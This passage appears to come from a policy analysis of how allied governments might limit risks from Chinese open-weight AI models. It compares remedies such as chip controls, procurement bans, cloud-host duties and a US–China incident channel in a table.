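Belfield thinks the institutions for the allied approach may take years or decades to build, while Chinese models are only months behind. Asia Society expects even modest technical exchanges and confidence-building measures with China to take at least one to two years. Allies therefore have good reason to adopt rules for hosts and government buyers now, since these don't need Beijing's consent. Preventing the release of dangerous weights in China requires the agreement of Chinese developers or their government, so delaying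 negotiations until the allied system is finished would leave that danger in place for years.

| Remedy | What it acts on | Premise it would weaken | Effect once people have the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls and measures against distillation | Capability | Outsiders are capable enough to matter, though only for a time | Slow later models only |
| Procurement bans | Market | None for misuse; they reduce accidents and sabotage in government and infrastructure | Still bind lawful users |
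| Testing as a condition of market access | Market and safeguards | Outsiders guard their models less well | Stops lawful use, but not attackers |
| Public risk assessments | Safeguards, through publicity | Outsiders guard their models less well; they also help defenders, so less depends on the least guarded model | Still useful to defenders |
| Host and cloud duties | Safeguards | Outsiders' models are less well guarded, where a regulated host runs them | Still work on hosted copies |
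| US–China incident channel | Consent | None directly; it could limit the damage from accidents | Still useful after an accident |
| Verified limits, through China, the G20 or the companies | Consent | Outsiders guard their models less well; standards would also no longer be allied-only | Affect later models only |
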